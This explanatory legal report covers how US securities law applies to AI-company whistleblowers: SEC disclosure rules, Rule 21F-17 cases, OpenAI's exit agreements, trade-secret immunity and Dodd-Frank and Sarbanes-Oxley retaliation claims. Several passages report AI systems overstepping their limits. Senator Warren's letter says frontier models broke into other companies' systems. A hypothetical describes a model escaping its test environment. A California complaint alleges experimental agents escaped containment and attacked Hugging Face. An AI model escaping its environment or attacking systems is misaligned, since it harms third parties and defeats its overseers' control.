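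The critics' examples look like weak evidence that Anthropic broke securities law by understating the danger. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25%, whereas the filing describes risks that advanced AI "could" pose. The SEC would have trouble showing that this difference deceived anyone, though a shareholder might call it a half-truth, because Amodei gave his estimate in public and it was already part of the total mix of information. The SEC would have a better case if Anthropic had kept a specific finding secret.

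The same applies to warnings that models "could" break into other companies' systems. Warren wrote in her letter that models from several frontier companies, including Anthropic, had already done this. A company that described such an incident only as a possibility could face the argument that the SEC used against Facebook. Incidents the company had already announced would make a poor case, but an employee who knew of a serious undisclosed one would have much more to report.

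Anthropic has told investors that its models might be dangerous, which makes it harder to write a tip claiming that they weren't warned. But its filing also contains many specific statements that employees can check. As Chakravorti notes, Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

### Proposals for an AI disclosure rule

The SEC has no disclosure rule specifically about AI, but it adopted one for cybersecurity in 2023. Listed companies must report a material cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and must describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risks.

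Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to do the same for AI. They propose a new item on Form 8-K for material AI incidents, a permanent section on AI in annual reports, and official guidance on what is material. They would also reverse parts of a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to raise money without going public. When they published their brief in October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were private and had no duty to file these reports.

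In a study of 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, nearly all the filings concerned commercial matters, such as licensing deals and purchases of computing power, rather than risks. In 2024, 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk factor in their annual reports, but much of what they wrote was boilerplate.

A rule requiring listed companies to disclose material AI incidents would help whistleblowers, because silence about such an incident would breach a specific duty. At present, an employee usually has to find a misleading statement. But the examples in the brief are mostly commercial, such as service outages and errors that affect many customers. If a model escaped its test environment and staff caught it before it did any damage, the company might reasonably decide that the incident was not material, even though safety researchers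 would probably consider it one of the most important events of the year.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a more modest proposal in December 2025, recommending that companies define what they mean by AI, say how their boards oversee it, if at all, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, would rather rely on the general principle of materiality than write a rule for each new technology.

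### No known case against a frontier company

The SEC has announced no enforcement action over a frontier AI company's statements about safety. The nearest thing to one was an investigation into whether OpenAI had misled its investors, which the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024. The agency had subpoenaed the company and was examining Sam Altman's internal messages, according to Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024).

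The investigation began after the board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He soon regained the job. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled* recounts that the directors had said he was not "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They did not explain what he had concealed, so there was no clear sign that the investigation was about safety. Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has announced an outcome, and the investigation may have ended long ago.

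In a letter about OpenAI's planned share offering, a group of state attorneys general also asked the SEC to examine the company's filings closely, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. They were worried about conflicts of interest and executives' business dealings rather than dangerous models.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under state law after experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

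These are only allegations, but they describe the kind of contradiction between public assurances and internal facts that the SEC looks for. To bring its own case, the SEC would need to show that OpenAI's assurances were connected to a sale of securities, perhaps because the company repeated them in a funding round, and that they would have mattered to investors.

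## Contracts that keep employees from talking to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from talking to SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The wording of an employment contract can be enough to break the rule, even if the company has not deceived investors. OpenAI staff relied on this rule when they complained to the SEC in 2024 about agreements they had signed, so they did not have to show that a model was dangerous or that the company had lied about it.

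### What the rule forbids

The rule bars "any action to impede" such a report, according to the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, so enforcing a confidentiality agreement is only one way to break it. The rule also applies to private companies. It protects employees as well as investors, contractors and outside experts who test a model under a confidentiality agreement.

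The rule makes an exception for agreements about information from a lawyer's representation of a client, so an AI company can still hold its in-house lawyers to their duty of confidentiality. If an employee contacts the SEC, the rule's second paragraph lets SEC staff talk to that employee without asking the company's lawyers for permission, which legal ethics rules might otherwise require.

A company can break the rule with a clause it never enforces. In May 2026 the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 because about 148 departing employees had given up any SEC whistleblower award in exchange for severance pay. Their agreements still expressly allowed them to file complaints with the SEC. According to *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the SEC knew of no attempt to enforce the clause and of no one who had kept quiet because of it. Foot Locker had started removing the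 clause before SEC staff contacted it, but it missed some of its templates.

The SEC has a practical reason to act against such clauses without waiting for a victim, because someone who reads one and decides not to call leaves no record. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* quotes Creola Kelly, the head of the SEC's whistleblower office, as calling direct communication with whistleblowers a "critical part of the SEC's oversight mandate".

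A company could argue that a clause like Foot Locker's impedes nobody, because the rule is about communicating with the SEC and the clause is about money. The SEC's view is that Congress created awards to encourage reporting, so taking them away is an obstacle. Companies have settled these cases. As a result, no court has decided whether the wording the SEC objects to stops anyone from coming forward (Troutman Pepper Locke, *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections*, 2026). A case about a clause that requires permission to report would probably be easier for the SEC to defend in court.

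The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared the SEC with the Internal Revenue Service, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). Only the SEC reported taking direct action against restrictive agreements. The FTC has instead published statements that contracts impeding its investigations are unenforceable, and OSHA will not approve the settlement of a retaliation complaint if it restricts later reports to the government.

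### The clauses the SEC has penalized

The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could be fired for discussing the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. KBR had written the statement before Dodd-Frank, and the SEC knew of nobody the statement had silenced. The company changed the wording and agreed to try to contact US employees who had signed the old version since August 2011. According to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, one of the firm's clients prompted the case. The firm later represented the OpenAI whistleblowers.

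Requiring notice can deter people almost as much as requiring permission, because someone who has to warn the company first cannot report anonymously. BlueLinx, a building products distributor, had some departing employees agree to notify its legal department before they disclosed confidential information.

Many of the cases involve contracts in which employees waive their right to whistleblower awards. Private companies can face these cases too. Monolith Resources, a private energy company, settled one in 2023. In September 2024 the SEC announced settlements with seven public companies, including the credit bureaus Equifax and TransUnion, over similar waivers.

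A ban on disparaging the company can also break the rule if it makes no exception for the SEC. NeuStar, a telecommunications data company, went further and explicitly barred former employees from disparaging it to the SEC, among other bodies. Those who did could lose all but $100 of their severance pay.

The hedge fund manager Two Sigma made departing employees state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. The agreements also contained a general exception for reporting, but the SEC objected that the requirement could expose whistleblowers and cost them their severance pay, according to the National Law Review.

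The largest penalty was against J.P. Morgan Securities, for confidentiality agreements with clients rather than employees. The firm had clients sign the agreements before it paid them to settle certain disputes. Clients could answer questions from the SEC but could not contact it themselves. An AI company that settled with an unhappy investor on the same terms would run the same risk.

| Case | What people had to agree to | Penalty | Large enough for an award? |
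|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, 2015 | Get approval before discussing an internal investigation | $130,000 | No |
| BlueLinx, 2016 | Notify the company of disclosures and give up awards | $265,000 | No |
| NeuStar, 2016 | Never disparage the company, even to the SEC | $180,000 | No |
| Monolith Resources, 2023 | Give up awards | $225,000 | No |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | Keep settlements and the facts behind them secret | $18 million | Yes |
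| Seven companies, September 2024 | Give up awards | $19,500 to $1.39 million | Only one |
| Foot Locker, 2026 | Give up awards | $148,000 | No |

Most of these penalties fall below the $1 million threshold, so the person who reported the contract could not have earned an award from that case alone. Foot Locker paid $1,000 for each agreement. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton thinks this rate could become a benchmark (*SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker*, 2026). At that rate, a company would have to use more than 1,000 illegal agreements before a whistleblower could be paid. A bad contract is worth more to a whistleblower as part of a larger case. Two Sigma, for example, paid $90 million in a case mainly about weaknesses in its investment models.

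Lawyers for whistleblowers want bigger fines. In January 2023 Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto complained to the SEC about contracts at the video game publisher Electronic Arts and the payments company Block. Fortune (2023) reported the firm's argument that the contracts showed "willful disregard" for the law after so many public cases.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. In a letter to Sam Altman that summer, two Democrats in Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote that former employees who criticized the company would lose all their vested equity, the ownership stake they had already earned.

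Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked nearly $2 million of vested equity so that he could warn the public about the technology. They credit the press with making OpenAI back down and write that the law gave him little protection.

He would have faced a harder choice than someone who stood to lose a few months' severance pay. Equity can make up most of the wealth of an employee at a successful start-up. While the company is private, employees also largely depend on it to arrange sales of their shares, so it has power over them long after they leave.

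According to the Press Herald (2024), Altman said that OpenAI had voided the terms in May 2024 and had never used its right to cancel vested equity. Never using the right is not a defense under Rule 21F-17, and Foot Locker never enforced its clause either.

Kokotajlo was also one of the 13 signers of the "Right to Warn" letter, published on June 4, 2024. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the signers, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, objected that sweeping confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up about risks. They asked AI companies for four commitments: to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks or threatening people's equity over it; to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts; to support a culture of open criticism; and not to retaliate against employees who went public with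 confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last request goes far beyond Rule 21F-17, which does not protect public statements. The request would let employees disclose a danger even if no one had broken a law.

### The complaint to the SEC

One or more OpenAI whistleblowers then used the narrower existing protection by filing a formal complaint with the SEC. On July 1, their lawyers wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, urging him to act on the complaint. The Washington Post first reported the letter, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

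Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four violations the whistleblowers alleged. OpenAI's ban on disparagement made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements contained the violations, and give up compensation that Congress intended for whistleblowers.

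The allegations against OpenAI required no new legal theory, because the SEC had already penalized NeuStar over non-disparagement clauses, KBR over requiring employees to get consent before disclosing information, J.P. Morgan over secret agreements and Monolith over waivers of whistleblower awards. The whistleblowers attached copies of OpenAI's agreements to their complaint, but the complaint remains confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the agreements' wording with the wording in those cases.

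The lawyers asked the SEC to do four things:

- make OpenAI hand over every contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement
- make it tell all past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC
- fine it for every improper agreement
- direct it to correct the "culture of secrecy" that its past actions had created

Most of these requests were realistic. The SEC can demand documents in an investigation and routinely imposes fines, and KBR had agreed to contact the people who signed its statement. Changing a company's culture by order would have been harder.

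The lawyers also made the rule sound more relevant to AI safety than it is. Stephen Kohn, who signed the letter, wrote that employees needed to know they could raise concerns about the technology with federal authorities. But Rule 21F-17 covers only communications with the SEC about possible securities violations. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to tell the Department of Homeland Security that a model could help someone make nerve gas would have needed a different law to override her contract.

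The letter also relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told agencies to use existing laws against the technology's risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the rule did not change.

### OpenAI's answer and the SEC's silence

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on August 1 and gave OpenAI two weeks to respond. He asked whether the company had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had agreed, and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time.

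The question about permission was useful because a list of requests from OpenAI would be evidence that employees believed they had to ask. Having no requests to list could mean either that employees had nothing to report or that the clause had deterred them from even asking.

OpenAI had written to five other senators the day before. According to NDTV, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, pledged that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreement was mutual, meaning that the company also promised not to disparage the employee. Mutual agreements are common in settlements, but they would still need an exception for talking to the SEC.

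These pledges covered criticism and equity, the two subjects that had embarrassed OpenAI in the press. A promise not to enforce a non-disparagement clause does not remove a clause that requires employees to get consent before reporting, or one that waives their right to a whistleblower award.

The SEC has announced no case against OpenAI over its contracts, and whether it investigated them is not public. It might have decided that OpenAI had already fixed the problem, although KBR and Foot Locker changed their agreements and still paid penalties. Or it may have dropped the complaint, along with others, as its priorities changed. OpenAI did change its exit terms, but it announced the change in May, before the whistleblowers' lawyers wrote to Gensler, so press coverage probably did more to cause it than the SEC complaint did.

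### What a company may still forbid

Rule 21F-17 leaves most of a confidentiality agreement intact. An AI company can forbid its engineers to give training methods to a competitor, post internal test results online or brief a journalist. Its agreement should state clearly that employees may report possible violations to the government without asking or telling the company, as KBR's revised statement did. However, a general exception for such reports, which Foot Locker and Two Sigma both had, does not make a clause lawful if it discourages reporting in some other way.

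The rule does not help an employee who takes information to an outside safety group. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with one. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Twenty House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information.

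Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, was more cautious. He said existing law protects Californians who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to a safety organization and thought there probably shouldn't be one, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. He didn't know what the researchers had shared, and he said the firings could be wrong even if they were legal.

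If an OpenAI researcher gave the SEC evidence that the company was misleading its investors, the company could not lawfully use a confidentiality agreement to stop her. She would be in a much weaker position if she had sent the same evidence to a safety group first.

### Trade secrets

A company can also sue a former employee for disclosing trade secrets, meaning valuable business information that it takes reasonable steps to keep secret. At an AI company, these could include a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its training methods and perhaps its internal test results.

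The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity from such lawsuits, and from prosecution, under federal and state trade secret law. The whistleblower must disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act also allows disclosure in a court document filed under seal. Companies are supposed to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If a company leaves it out of an employee's agreement, it cannot collect double damages or legal fees from that employee in a lawsuit under the act.

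The immunity is broader than Rule 21F-17 in some ways, because it applies to reports to federal, state and local officials and to suspected violations of any law. An engineer could give a secret test report to her lawyer before deciding whether to contact the SEC, which matters because anonymous whistleblowers who want an award must file through a lawyer.

But she has to suspect that someone broke the law. If the company has told its investors the truth about a dangerous model and violated no other law, she could lose the immunity by sending its secrets to an official. The immunity also does not cover disclosures to journalists or address claims for breach of contract.

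Employees may have to prove that they qualify for immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer. He argued that he was immune because he was reporting wrongdoing. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the lawsuit because the court did not yet have evidence of what was in the documents or how he planned to use them.

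### Taking documents

The right to tell the SEC about a document does not clearly include a right to copy it. Neither Rule 21F-17 nor the Defend Trade Secrets Act specifies which files an employee may take, and the act does not excuse breaking into a system to get them. Judges have mostly decided case by case, weighing the public's interest in exposing wrongdoing against the company's interest in protecting its secrets.

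In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee of a defense contractor copied almost 11 gigabytes of data while preparing to report a suspected fraud on the government. The Ninth Circuit saw some merit in protecting whistleblowers who take documents, but it held her liable for breaking her confidentiality agreement because she had copied so much data unrelated to her claims.

Charles Erhart was an internal auditor at BofI, a San Diego bank that sued him for taking confidential documents. In 2017 a federal judge let him argue that public policy protected him, but he would have to show that what he took was reasonably related to his whistleblowing.

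An AI engineer would probably be safest copying only documents that she already had permission to open and that directly support her tip, and giving them only to the SEC or her lawyer. One example is a draft test report that contradicts what the chief executive told investors. Copying the safety team's entire shared folder would go too far, and copying model weights would be reckless, since the SEC does not need them to prove that someone lied. She could also avoid copying anything by describing the report on Form TCR and telling the SEC where to find it.

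She should be especially careful about using a colleague's password or getting around access controls. If a US court finds that she obtained information through a crime, she cannot receive an award for it.

### How much force the rule has now

By November 2024, the SEC had brought 32 cases over efforts to impede whistleblowers, according to GAO. It brought 11 of them in fiscal 2024, more than in any earlier year. After Two Sigma's settlement in January 2025, the SEC brought no similar case for 16 months.

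Law firms disagree about how much of a priority cases over these contracts still are for the SEC. In March 2026, Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* reported that the SEC had de-emphasized them. Two months later, Foot Locker settled the first such case under Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chair in 2025. Troutman Pepper Locke saw the settlement as a sign that protecting whistleblowers was still a priority, while Debevoise thought the SEC would be less active but still pursue clear violations. Debevoise's view fits the record better, since the SEC does not appear to have announced another such case by early December 2026. That is one settlement in almost two years, compared with 11 in a single year before that.

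Both firms still tell the companies they advise to check their agreements, so the rule probably still influences what large companies put in new contracts. It may help people who signed old contracts less.

Many of those people may not know that a clause is unenforceable. Most of the specialists GAO interviewed said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements can discourage reporting, because employees may fear breaking an agreement that a court would probably never enforce. Some also said that the cost of a lawyer, or of a legal fight with the company, can deter people. The specialists came from six organizations that GAO selected for their experience with whistleblowing, and GAO did not measure how many people had kept quiet. Still, their account is consistent with that of the AI employee in Wilson and colleagues' survey who assumed that contacting the government was forbidden.

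A future SEC could be stricter about old contracts, but it will not have long to seek fines. If OpenAI stopped using its exit terms in May 2024, as Altman said, the SEC generally has until May 2029, four months after the next president takes office, to seek a fine over the last agreements that contained them. The SEC would have until 2034 to seek a cease-and-desist order, but an order without a penalty could not lead to an award.

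## Protection from retaliation under federal securities law

Two federal laws let employees take legal action against an employer that punishes them for reporting securities fraud. Dodd-Frank applies to private and public companies, but it protects only people who reported to the SEC in writing before the retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects people who tell only their managers, but it mostly covers companies that must file public reports. An engineer at a private AI company who has told only her manager before the company retaliates usually has no protection under either law.

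### The two laws compared

| | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers? | Any, private or public | Companies with public reporting duties, their subsidiaries and some contractors |
| What must the report concern? | A possible violation of securities law | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of an SEC rule, or fraud against shareholders |
| Who must receive it? | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation | A supervisor, someone at the company with power to investigate, a federal agency or Congress |
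| Where does the employee complain? | Federal court | The Labor Department, then federal court if the department is slow |
| By when? | Three years after learning of the retaliation, to be safe | 180 days after the retaliation or after learning of it |
| What must she prove? | The employer acted "because of" her report | Her report was a contributing factor |
| What can she recover? | Her job, double back pay with interest, and legal costs | Her job, back pay with interest, other losses and legal costs |
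| Can the employer force arbitration? | Usually, if her contract requires it | No |

Both laws prohibit an employer from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening or harassing an employee for reporting, or treating her worse at work in other ways. A company could break either law by cutting off a safety evaluator's access to its newest models because she reported, even if it kept her on full pay. But both laws protect only lawful acts. If an engineer reports a fraud and also uses a colleague's password to copy files, the company can fire her for using the password.

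Dodd-Frank's deadline for retaliation lawsuits is badly drafted. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the important facts. It also sets an absolute limit of ten years, which would never matter if both shorter limits applied. People usually know at once that they have lost their jobs, so it is safest to sue within three years of the retaliation.

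### Dodd-Frank: tell the SEC first

Digital Realty Trust, a real estate investment company, fired Paul Somers after he accused a supervisor of illegally removing some of the company's internal controls, according to Courthouse News. Midpage's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* recounts that he had reported only inside the company and had not pursued a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley. He sued under Dodd-Frank instead.

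Somers had a reasonable argument that Dodd-Frank protected his internal report. One clause of the act forbids retaliation for disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports. The SEC's rules at the time supported his interpretation. But Dodd-Frank also defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and in 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously held that Somers did not meet that definition. Justice Ginsburg wrote that courts could not dispense with the condition to "tell the SEC", though she acknowledged that this reading would protect fewer people.

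Vanatko (2018), in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, explains that the clause about Sarbanes-Oxley still protects an employee who has told the SEC and then suffers retaliation for an internal report. Suppose an engineer emails the SEC on Monday and tells her manager about the fraud on Tuesday. If he fires her on Wednesday for what she told him, she has a claim under Dodd-Frank, even if he knows nothing about the email. If she had told him first and he had fired her before she wrote to the SEC, she would have no such claim.

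Many people report internally before they go to the SEC, which is the riskier order. About 80% of those who received SEC awards in 2016 had done so, according to figures the Court considered.

SEC Rule 21F-2 (reproduced by FindLaw, 2025) protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they report to the SEC in writing, but they do not have to use Form TCR. An email to SEC staff would qualify an engineer for this protection, but a phone call would not. She would still need the form to qualify for an award. If she also reports internally, that report is protected only if it concerns the same subject as her report to the SEC. For example, if she wrote to the agency about inflated revenue, Dodd-Frank would not protect a later complaint to her manager about an unrelated false claim that the company had tested a model.

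The SEC can bring its own case against an employer that retaliates, but it rarely does. In April 2025 it listed only five cases based on retaliation, the first from 2014. It has also accused Adam Rogas, who ran the private start-up NS8, of cutting off an employee's access to company systems and then firing him. The employee had raised concerns that the company was overstating its number of paying customers. An engineer who knew that an AI start-up was inflating its sales could be in a similar position.

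A private company can often keep a Dodd-Frank claim out of court because many employment contracts require arbitration, a private hearing before someone other than a judge. Sarbanes-Oxley voids such requirements for claims under that law, but Dodd-Frank's section on retaliation against SEC whistleblowers contains no similar ban. Federal appeals courts therefore let employers send these claims to arbitration in *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014) and *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019).

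In March 2025, Senators Grassley and Warren reintroduced the SEC Whistleblower Reform Act, which would extend Dodd-Frank's protection to internal reports and void agreements that waive a whistleblower's rights. The bill had gone to a Senate committee, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). The bill would help employees of private AI companies most, because Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect them when they report only to a manager.

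### Sarbanes-Oxley: listed companies and their contractors

An employee can qualify for protection under Sarbanes-Oxley without contacting the government. Under the text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, she can tell a supervisor or anyone else at the company who has authority to investigate or stop misconduct. Telling a friend on another team, a journalist, or an outside safety group would not be enough. Telling a member of Congress would count, although it would not qualify her for protection under Dodd-Frank.

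The law applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports, and to subsidiaries whose results appear in the parent's accounts. Anthropic has had to file regular reports since it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its employees now have this protection. Employees of xAI should have it through SpaceX, and those of Google DeepMind through Alphabet, but many of DeepMind's researchers work in London, and the statute does not mention employees abroad. OpenAI's employees will generally lack this protection until the company lists, because a confidential draft registration statement does not register any shares.

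The law also bars a company's officers, employees and contractors from retaliating, so an engineer can bring a claim against the executive who fired her as well as against the company.

For years it was unclear whether employees of a public company's contractors had any protection. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public but, like most mutual funds, had no employees of their own. Lawson had complained about how the managers accounted for costs, and Zang about inaccuracies in a draft registration statement. Both said their employers had retaliated. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (Ginsburg, 2014), the Supreme Court held that a contractor may not retaliate against its own employees for reporting fraud related to the public company it serves. Ginsburg pointed out that Enron's outside accountants had helped with its fraud,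 and that some who tried to expose it had suffered for doing so.

Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling would let a babysitter sue a parent who worked at Walmart after a dispute about fraud by the parent's teenage son. The majority thought such cases far-fetched and did not set a precise limit. According to an article on JD Supra, the full extent of contractors' liability remains unclear.

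In the AI industry, the ruling matters most to outside testers. Suppose Anthropic hired a small firm to test a model and then told shareholders that the firm had found no serious problems. If an analyst at the firm told her boss that the statement was false, and he fired her to keep Anthropic's business, she would have a good argument under *Lawson*. Her case would be weaker if the firm tested the model for free, because the firm might not be a contractor.

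A private AI developer that supplies models to a listed company might also be a contractor. But *Lawson* would be of little use to an employee who reported only that the developer had deceived its own investors, since that fraud would not involve the listed company.

### When is a belief reasonable?

An employee can be protected even if she is mistaken about the violation. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she must reasonably believe that the conduct violates one of the laws listed in the statute. Under Dodd-Frank, she must reasonably believe that her information relates to a "possible violation" of securities law, which appears slightly easier to meet.

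Courts usually divide reasonable belief into two parts. The employee must actually have believed there was a violation, and a reasonable person with her training and knowledge could have believed it too. A machine-learning engineer would probably still be protected after a mistake about securities law that would defeat a claim by the company's chief lawyer.

Suppose an engineer at a listed AI company writes to her manager: "This model can help a novice make a virus, and it would be reckless to release it." She may be right, but she doesn't mention fraud, investors or any SEC rule. If the company fires her, its lawyers will say that she reported a danger rather than a violation. Her own lawyer could reply that the managers must have understood how much the danger would matter to shareholders, but that argument is weak if she never said so.

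An employee would be much better protected if she wrote: "Our September prospectus says outside experts approved every model we have released. They didn't approve the one we released in August, so I think we're misleading shareholders." She does not need to cite a statute. Her belief could still have been reasonable even if a second group of experts had approved the model without her knowledge.

An engineer at a listed company can also report a problem with its procedures. If the staff who write its quarterly reports never see serious test results, she could say that the company appears to be violating the SEC's rule on disclosure controls. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any SEC rule, so she would not need to accuse anyone of lying.

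The Sarbanes-Oxley list also includes wire fraud, which means using phones or the internet in a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property. The victim does not have to be an investor. If a sales team emailed a hospital a fake safety report to win a contract, an engineer who told her manager about it could argue that she had reported wire fraud. Judges have disagreed about whether the fraud must also affect shareholders, so mentioning any effect on them, such as false revenue figures, could help her claim.

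An employee who reports a dangerous AI model will struggle to identify a violation covered by federal securities law's retaliation protections if the company has described the model accurately to investors, customers and everyone else.

### What Murray v. UBS changed

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS fired him about a month after the second complaint. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor who recommended removing him had recently given him a strong performance review.

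Murray sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, which divides the burden of proof. The employee must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. Under this demanding standard, an employer that showed only a 60% chance that it would have fired the employee anyway would probably lose.

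A jury found for Murray, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the verdict in 2022 because the jury was not required to find that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that an employee does not have to prove that her employer was hostile to her. For example, a manager might like and admire an engineer but move her off his team because her report has made her colleagues uncomfortable. He would still be treating her worse because she reported.

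Justice Alito agreed with the result but added that some proof of intent was still necessary. The law firm Ogletree explains that he meant the employee's report must have been one of the reasons for the decision.

The case then went back to the Second Circuit, and Murray lost again. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" UBS's decision. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges held that this was too broad, because the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. Her report affected the process of firing her, but it may not have contributed to the decision to do so.

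Murray's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case again. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Anand, Karlan and colleagues, 2025) argued that eight other federal appeals courts used the definition the Second Circuit had rejected. According to the *Murray Cert Reply* (2025), UBS called the difference "pure semantics". The reply answered that a court would hardly throw out a jury's verdict over semantics. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on November 24, 2025.

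An engineer may therefore have an easier case in San Francisco than in New York. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, used the broader definition in a 2019 railroad case under a law with the same burden of proof. However, the Second Circuit argued that courts should not apply that definition to Sarbanes-Oxley claims.

This may not help with a claim under Dodd-Frank. Its retaliation section uses the words "because of" and does not adopt the two-step test from *Murray*. An employer could therefore argue that an employee must prove she would have kept her job if she had not reported, which is harder than proving that her report contributed to the decision to fire her.

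### One engineer before and after a listing

Suppose a private AI company raises money in March 2027. It tells investors that outside experts have tested all its models, but one of its engineers knows that they never tested the latest one. The company goes public on September 1 and repeats the statement in its prospectus. The engineer earns $300,000 a year, and if the company fired her, she would spend a year out of work. The table shows her claims under federal securities law in four versions of the story.

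| What she does | When the company fires her | Dodd-Frank? | Sarbanes-Oxley? | Back pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager in April | May 2027 | No | No | None |
| Files a Form TCR in April | May 2027 | Yes | No | $600,000 |
| Tells her manager in October | November 1, 2027 | No | Yes | $300,000 |
| Files a Form TCR, then tells her manager in October | November 1, 2027 | Yes | Yes | $600,000 |

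If she tells only her manager in April, she is in the same position as Somers, except that her company is private and she never had a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. Filing a Form TCR after her dismissal would not give her a claim. She would have to rely on state law, as the engineer Devin Kim did when he sued xAI.

The outcome could change if the company fired her for her April report after it listed. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids a company with registered securities from firing someone for a protected report, and the text does not require that the securities were already registered when she made it. She would have a reasonable argument, though the company would probably dispute it.

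If an employee of a private AI company files a Form TCR with the SEC in April, Dodd-Frank protects her from retaliation even though the company is private. She can ask a court for her job back, double back pay, interest and legal fees, and she should sue by May 2030. Because she has told nobody at the company, she must show that it found out or suspected she had reported to the SEC. The company may also be able to force her into arbitration.

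If she tells her manager in October, after the listing, she has until April 29, 2028 to complain to the Labor Department. OSHA, part of the department, investigates first. Either side can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the department's Administrative Review Board. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can usually take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. This period is separate from the 180 days she has to file the complaint.

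She can also seek compensation under Sarbanes-Oxley for other losses the retaliation caused. If she misses the April deadline, she will probably have no claim under either law, because she did not write to the SEC before her dismissal.

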